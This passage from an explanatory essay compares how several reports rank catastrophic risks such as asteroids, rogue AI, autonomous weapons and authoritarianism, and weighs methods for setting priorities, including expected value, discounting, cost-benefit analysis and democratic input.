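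The Foundation did not score or rank the risks. In a chart comparing reports on global risk, the World Academy of Art and Science numbers the risks from 1 to 5, with asteroids last. These numbers match the order of the chapters, though they could easily be mistaken for a ranking.

The report argues for better international cooperation, and it may include asteroids partly because governments are handling them well. That would be an odd reason for putting them in a ranking of unsolved problems. The World Academy of Art and Science notes that the Foundation contrasts the coordinated response to asteroids with the lack of anything comparable for tipping points in the climate and other natural systems. Romana Kofler, who wrote the asteroid chapter, works for the United Nations office that helps countries coordinate that response.

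The AI chapter is about commanders relying on AI systems, not about systems that escape control. The Foundation's list has no chapter on rogue AI, dictatorship or natural pandemics. It covers only five of the biggest risks, so an omission doesn't mean that the Foundation considers a risk unimportant.

### Seventeen threats to health

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a report in which dozens of experts assessed 17 threats. They measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The commission calculated how much of this loss policy could still prevent by taking the gap between the best and worst plausible futures in its model (Anderson 2026, *Is The World Ending?*). The largest gap was 23.1 billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100, for obesity (Dockrill 2026, *Experts Identified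 The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*).

Fifteen of the threats are on the list because policy could prevent more than a billion DALYs from each. The commission sets apart the other two, nuclear war followed by famine and malicious AI, because they could cause extinction. Malicious AI includes using AI to make biological weapons. Asteroids and supervolcanoes could also cause extinction, but the commission left them out because it considered them too unlikely to matter before 2100. It also left out "mirror life", artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made them yet and it is too early to measure the danger.

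A rough calculation shows how much probability matters here. If the 8 billion people now alive have 40 years left on average, they would lose about 320 billion years of life in an extinction. The commission quotes the 2022 forecasting tournament's figures for extinction from AI, which are about 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists. The expected loss is therefore 1.3 billion years on the superforecasters' figure and 9.6 billion on the specialists'. Ord's estimate of 1 in a million for asteroids and comets gives 320,000 years, about a three-thousandth of a billion.

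By this measure, AI would barely qualify on the superforecasters' figure, and obesity would outrank it on either figure. That would change if the calculation included people not yet born. The tournament figures also fit the commission's category poorly, because they cover extinction caused by any AI, including systems that nobody intended to be harmful.

World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes the commission's result as a new framework for setting priorities among diverse threats. The framework works best for familiar causes of illness, for which researchers have long records. For rare disasters, the commission had to rely on judgements about probability.

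### The four threats side by side

In the table, "not asked" means an exercise used a fixed list without a separate item for the threat. "Not chosen" means the organisers could have included the threat but did not. "Ranked low" applies only to items that people compared with others and placed near the bottom.

| Exercise | Asteroids | Rogue AI | Autonomous weapons | Authoritarian politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
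| RAND, 2024 | Assessed, not ranked | Assessed as part of AI, not ranked | Not asked | Not asked |
| *One Earth* scan, 2026 | Not in the top 15 | Not in the top 15 | 14th | Surveillance states 7th |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Not asked; broader category ranked low for 2026 | Not asked; all harms from AI 30th at two years, 5th at ten | Not asked | Not asked; censorship and surveillance ranked low for 2026 |
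| Global Challenges Foundation, 2026 | Chosen | Not chosen | Not chosen; AI in military decisions chosen | Not chosen |
| *Lancet* commission, 2026 | Left out as too unlikely | Not chosen; malicious AI set apart for extinction potential | Not chosen | Not chosen |

None of the five exercises ranks all four threats, and even a very long list would not guarantee a ranking. *A list of lists of large catastrophes* describes how Tähtinen and colleagues tried to list essentially every threat that a society could face by reading 1,714 documents and interviewing 54 experts. Such a list is less likely to omit a threat because nobody thought of it, but someone still has to decide what makes one threat worse than another.

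The Foundation chose asteroids and the *Lancet* commission ruled them out, but they may agree on how likely an impact is. The Foundation considered how bad an impact would be and how well countries cooperate, while the commission considered how much harm people could realistically prevent by 2100. For asteroids that amount is small, because an impact is very unlikely.

Surveillance came seventh in the *One Earth* scan, but only about 1% of the Forum's respondents chose censorship and surveillance for 2026. The scan was designed to find neglected dangers without tying them to a single year, while the Forum asked for the most likely crisis in 2026. The Forum also let each person choose only one risk, so surveillance would have received no votes even if every respondent had thought it was the second most likely crisis.

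Military AI ranks higher than autonomous weapons because the two categories cover different things. AI in nuclear weapons systems came first in the scan, and the Foundation chose AI in military decision-making. Both of these include software that advises a commander or analyses warnings without choosing targets. Treating them as rankings of autonomous weapons would greatly overstate experts' concern about the weapons themselves.

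The scan drew on a few dozen specialists, many of whom study catastrophes, while the Forum's much larger group included many people who run companies or government departments. The two groups also answered different questions about different periods, so the results can't show how much of the difference arises because specialists worry more about surveillance and executives more about trade. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the same list, with the same period and the same scoring.

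## From the likeliest threat to the first priority

Where a government should spend its next million dollars depends on how much harm the money would prevent. Knowing the exact probability of every threat isn't enough to decide this, because money may barely reduce some very large risks.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

People choosing between causes often compare them on three criteria. *Scale* is how much harm a problem does, which for a risk means the harm it would cause multiplied by its probability. *Tractability* is how easy it is to make progress on the problem. *Neglectedness* is how little work other people are doing on it. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* uses these criteria, though it calls tractability "solvability".

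Neglectedness matters because people tend to do the cheapest and most useful work first, so extra money usually achieves less in a crowded field. It is only a clue, since people may neglect a problem because nobody can do anything about it. What finally counts is

harm prevented per dollar = expected harm × share of it that the money removes ÷ cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official has $1 billion to spend on either asteroids or rogue AI, and that a catastrophe of either kind would kill all 8 billion people. A telescope would find most of the undiscovered asteroids early enough for people to deflect any on course to hit the Earth. The example also assumes that no known measure reduces the AI risk. The last column of the table changes only that assumption.

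| | Asteroids | Rogue AI | Rogue AI, one input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance this century | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 5% |
| Expected deaths if nobody acts | 80,000 | 400 million | 400 million |
| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | 80% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 64,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| Cost per death prevented | $15,600 | – | $2,500 |

The AI catastrophe is 5,000 times as likely as the asteroid one, but the telescope is the better purchase if spending on AI achieves nothing. If the money removes 0.1% of the AI risk, spending on AI is the better purchase by a factor of six. The two are equally good if it removes 0.016% of the AI risk, a reduction far too small for anyone to measure.

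Research might also find a measure where none is known yet. If it had a 1% chance of finding one that removed 10% of the risk, its expected effect would be the 0.1% reduction shown in the last column.

The result applies only to the next billion dollars. A second telescope that found 80% of what the first had missed would prevent 12,800 expected deaths, a fifth as many as the first for the same price. Further telescopes would soon be a waste of money, even though the first was a bargain.

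### What people spend now

NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requests $304 million for planetary defence, including $266 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope. It plans for the total to fall to $81 million in 2028, when most of the spending on the telescope will be over. A congressional committee has proposed $284 million for the telescope in fiscal year 2027, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). The Space Review puts the telescope's full cost at $1.2 billion and reports that it could launch as early as autumn 2027, ahead of its June 2028 deadline.

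Spending on this scale is fairly new. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) recounts that Congress set the search target in 2005 without funding it, so the search struggled for years.

Figures for AI safety are rougher. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated in November, lists 13 funders. Its figures for them add up to about $570 million for 2025, and its forecasts to about $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total probably overstates donations to AI safety. It counts some money twice, because funders give through one another, and it includes $1 billion that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has allocated to catastrophic risks in general. The forecast for Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, also fell from $350 million in an earlier edition to $200 million in the November one. Neither edition includes what AI companies and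 governments spend on safety.

Donors therefore gave AI safety a little under twice as much in 2025 as NASA requested for planetary defence, and the ratio for 2026 could be as high as six. By Ord's estimates, the AI risk is 100,000 times as large as the asteroid risk. AI safety may be badly underfunded by comparison, but NEO Surveyor has a well-defined task and a known cost, which few AI safety projects have. A comparison with spending on building AI may be more telling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, about $500 for every dollar those donors gave to safety.

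Arguments from neglectedness can go out of date quickly. An old table by 80,000 Hours put spending on AI safety research at about $10 million a year. The same article said its authors might switch to another problem if existential risks received about a hundred times as much money as they did then. Donations to AI safety are now more than fifty times the table's figure, though the two counts cover somewhat different things.

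Neglectedness is hard even to define for the other two threats. Governments spend large sums on courts, elections and auditors, which help keep rulers removable, but hardly anyone spends that money specifically to prevent a permanent world regime. Campaigners and diplomats work towards restrictions on autonomous weapons while armies pay to develop them, so an analyst would have to decide whose spending counts as work on the problem.

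### The argument from all future lives

The official in the example counted only the 8 billion people alive now. Many researchers on existential risk think this leaves out nearly everything at stake. Their argument for ranking threats by all the future lives that could be lost needs six premises. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley give the first three as the core of the argument's best-known version. The other three turn a claim about value into a rule for setting priorities.

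1. The expected number of future people is enormous.
2. Their lives would be good on the whole.
3. Other things being equal, it is better if the future contains more good lives.
4. An existential catastrophe would prevent nearly all of those lives, or make them far worse.
5. People can now do something to lower the chance of such a catastrophe.
6. The best option is the one with the highest expected value.

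In an early estimate, Carl Sagan calculated that about 500 trillion people are yet to come if the population stays steady and humanity lasts 10 million years, which is typical of a successful species. If we treat Ord's 1-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets as a chance of extinction, the expected loss is 500 million lives. A 1% chance of a war that kills a billion people, after which humanity recovers, has an expected loss of only 10 million. The argument therefore gives a very unlikely extinction 50 times the weight of a much likelier war.

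Of the four threats, this criterion lowers the ranking of autonomous weapons most, and it raises rogue AI, permanent tyranny and the very largest asteroids. It doesn't separate threats that would end the future completely, which still rank by probability and by how far people can reduce them.

### Discounting, missing people and tiny probabilities

Economists usually *discount* future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. At 3% a year, one death today counts as much as 19 deaths a century from now or 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now. The entire future of a steady population is then worth only about 34 years of the present, so the argument from future lives fails.

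Discounting makes sense for money because a dollar invested today can buy more later, but it is much harder to see why a person's death should matter less because it happens in 2500. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a discount rate of zero in its main calculation so that every generation counts equally, and then tests other rates. An awkward consequence of a zero rate is that, when the future is long enough, a tiny improvement in its prospects can justify almost any sacrifice by people living now.

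Other critics, including those who hold the person-affecting views that challenge Parfit's comparison, deny that more good lives make the future better. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite in *Democratising Risk*, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause. On such a view, the asteroid and the AI system each threaten about 8 billion people rather than 500 trillion, so the more likely massacre can again be the first priority.

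The rule of maximising expected value causes trouble when a vast possible gain meets a tiny probability. Bostrom supposes that the future could contain 10⁵⁴ years of life, lived mostly by simulated minds, and gives this estimate a 1% chance of being right. He concludes that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion lives. That is 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually give

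10⁵⁴ × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² years,

or about 10³⁰ lives of a hundred years each, which is ten billion times more. The slip makes no difference to his conclusion, and this is a good reason to distrust the method. If an error of ten billion cannot change the answer, the evidence hardly matters either.

Philosophers call a related puzzle *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers a thousand quadrillion happy days for a wallet. The chance that the stranger is telling the truth is tiny but not zero, and the promised reward is so large that someone who always maximised expected value would hand over the wallet.

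Defenders usually answer that the important risks are not minuscule, since even the sceptical superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. Cremer and Kemp object that this helps only for AI and leaves open what to do about far-fetched dangers. A donor also needs to know the chance that a particular gift will prevent the catastrophe, not just the chance that the catastrophe will happen, and the chance of preventing it could be one in a billion. Yet voting can be sensible even though one voter's chance of deciding a national election is also tiny. Voting differs from the wizard case because people understand how votes add up to a result and have seen it happen.

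### If the danger continues

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the premise that the expected future is enormous. People who argue from future lives often think the risk this century is high. But if it stays high, humanity will probably not last long enough to have that vast future.

Suppose that the risk of extinction is r in every century and that each century humanity survives is worth the same. The expected number of future centuries is

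(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r.

At Ord's total of 1 in 6, that is five centuries. Suppose people remove all of this century's risk, while later centuries stay as dangerous as before. The expected number rises to 1 ÷ r, or six. The gain is one century, whatever the value of r. A higher risk makes this century's safety work more likely to save humanity, but it also shortens the future that work protects, and the two effects cancel exactly. A century of life is a great deal, but it is roughly what the people living in that century have at stake anyway, so the multiplier of many thousands no longer applies.

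The usual reply is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. If the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later one, which is about Ord's figure for all natural risks, then humanity can expect to last about 8,300 centuries. Removing this century's risk would add about 1,700 more. So the argument works only if the risk falls by a factor of more than a thousand, fairly soon, and stays low. That might happen if people learn to control their most dangerous technologies, but they would have to keep doing so with every technology invented later, and there is no record of such a decline.

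Thorstad's point also affects which work is most valuable. Halving the risk in every century, from 1 in 6 to 1 in 12, raises the expected future from five centuries to eleven, a gain of six. Making a single century perfectly safe adds only one. A lasting institution that reduces risk could therefore matter more than a measure that reduces it further but only temporarily.

### Counting only people alive now

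Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need the future-lives argument, which "overshoots" because it would require extreme sacrifices that no electorate would accept. They think ordinary *cost-benefit analysis*, which converts a policy's good and bad effects into money and compares them, already justifies spending far more. Their analysis is for the United States and counts only catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people.

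They start from Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give a risk of at least 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They list measures to reduce it, such as prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, stronger arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk for that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

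Since 5 billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, that cut would lower each American's risk of dying by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people it saves 181,500 lives on average. American agencies put a price on such savings with the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million. The benefit is therefore

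181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion,

which falls to $646 billion if it arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year. This is still well above $400 billion. Counting only Americans alive today leaves about $517 billion. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, and with more typical values for a life and for the discount rate, the benefits come to more than 20 times the cost.

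The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. The package breaks even at about 0.06 points, but nobody has measured its effect on the risk, and Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 figure mainly as a low bar. Whether it is plausible also depends on how reliable Ord's probabilities are. The package has to remove only about a twentieth of the decade's risk if that risk is 1.85%, but half of it if the true risk is 0.2%, which is a lot to ask of any set of policies.

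They also expect returns to fall quickly as spending rises, partly because measures overlap. Suppose a pandemic needs both an outbreak and a failure to contain it, each with a 10% chance, so the risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of an outbreak cut the risk by half a percentage point. Better monitoring that halves the chance of a failure then cuts it by only a quarter of a point, though it would have cut it by half a point on its own. This is one reason they think a government that cared intensely about the far future would not reduce existential risk much further than one that followed cost-benefit analysis.

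Estimates of the cost of saving the life of someone alive today by reducing extinction risk are rough and differ widely. 80,000 Hours suggests that $100 billion might cut the century's risk of extinction by one percentage point, saving about 100 million lives on average at $1,000 each. It also reports a more detailed estimate by Greg Lewis of about $300,000 per life. Even Lewis's figure would be good value for an American agency that values a life at $7 million. But it would be a poor choice for a donor who could save a life for about $7,500 by paying for malaria nets, according to 80,000 Hours's figure for 2017. A government and a charity could therefore reasonably make different choices even if they agreed on all the evidence.

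Shulman and Thornley's method also works for asteroids, which they leave out. Ord puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid 1 to 10 km wide this century at 1 in 120,000. If such an impact killed half of all Americans, a figure invented for this example, the expected loss would be 1,375 American lives, worth $9.6 billion. Spread over the century and discounted at 7%, that falls to about $1.4 billion, barely more than the price of the NEO Surveyor telescope, which would remove only part of the risk. If only American lives count and they are discounted at this rate, the case for the telescope has to rest mostly on smaller asteroids, which are far more likely to hit. The telescope is much easier to justify if foreigners or future generations also count. In 2007 Jason Matheny, who saw no need to discount when studying extinction, found that halving the risk of an extinction-level impact was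 worth far more than it cost.

### Several catastrophes at once

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that testing each project separately and adopting every one whose benefits exceed its costs can fail when the projects are large compared with the whole economy.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a later date unless people prevent them, and each would halve what society can consume at that date. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption both now and later. The welfare formula makes each further loss hurt more as people get poorer:

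welfare = −(1 ÷ consumption now) − (1 ÷ consumption later).

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent either catastrophe alone, and preventing each one costs 35%, so both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Yet the best choice is to prevent only one, because paying for it leaves people too poor for the second to be worth another 35%.

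Each threat also raises the value of preventing the other. Society would pay 40% to prevent one of the two catastrophes, but only 33% if that catastrophe were the only one it faced. However, it would pay only 60% to prevent both, not 80%.

With three catastrophes, even dealing with the worst first can be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck give a case in which one project is the best choice if society can afford only one, but the best overall plan is to carry out only the other two. Someone picking projects one at a time would miss this plan. The result depends on how much more a loss hurts as people become poorer. If welfare follows the logarithm of consumption, a common and milder assumption, the ordinary test still works.

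Current costs are far smaller than this. NASA's planetary defence budget and the expected donations to AI safety together come to about 0.002% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion, so funding one hardly affects how much money is available for the other. The problem would become real if governments considered remedies on the scale of the threats, such as giving up most of the economic benefits of advanced AI.

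### Who should set the ranking

Each of these calculations includes a value judgement, such as how much weight to give to people who do not yet exist. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that the values in this field come from a small and unusual group. They say the field's dominant outlook combines three beliefs: that humans should use technology to become something greater, that the best outcome has the most total happiness, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. Few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers judged actions purely by their consequences, and only some of those would want to maximise total happiness.

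They also point out that much of the field's money comes from a few very rich people. Newer figures support them. Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, provided about 70% of the AI safety donations that Manifund lists for 2025. One couple's view of what matters can therefore influence people's work more than any published ranking does.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how likely disasters are separately from the ethical question of which futures are worth having. They also want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on policies before governments adopt them. They expect this to make decisions better as well as fairer, because varied groups can solve some problems better than groups of similar experts, and because people who would be harmed by an extreme measure are likely to stop it.

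There is little evidence on how the public would rank the four threats. In a 2023 poll by the Pew Research Center, 60% of Americans said that watching for asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, while only 12% said the same about sending people to the Moon. Yet NASA spends billions of dollars a year on human spaceflight, many times its budget for planetary defence. The public seems to care more about this catastrophic risk than its government does, which fits Cremer and Kemp's view that citizens are often more cautious than their leaders.

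Other surveys show how unsettled people's views are. In one that Shulman and Thornley report, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped out humanity. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. So an assembly might reach quite different conclusions depending on who prepared its briefing papers.

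One argument for leaving more to specialists is that most people have no reason to learn the relevant facts. In a survey of Americans that 80,000 Hours describes, more than 30% put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 in 10 million. Ord's estimate for natural risks alone is about 500 times higher. Answers to such questions can change enormously with the wording, but a vote would not correct a poor estimate of the asteroid risk. Future generations also cannot vote, so a democratic ranking may neglect them as badly as the experts' ranking neglects other people's values.

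Specialists should estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth and whether a safety method works, but the public has a much stronger claim to decide which dangers are worth accepting. Cost-benefit analysis already gives the public some say, because it values safety by what citizens will pay for it. Shulman and Thornley would extend it to include what people will pay out of moral concern for future generations. At $5 a year per American, that would provide $1.65 billion a year for projects such as shelters from which survivors could rebuild.

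Willingness to pay is an imperfect measure of what people want, since richer people can afford to pay more. We also cannot use it to decide whether to accept a remedy that could itself do permanent harm. It matters little if a few astronomers and officials choose to build a telescope, because it endangers nobody. But constant surveillance could help a future tyrant, so the people who would have to live under it should have a say before anyone builds it.
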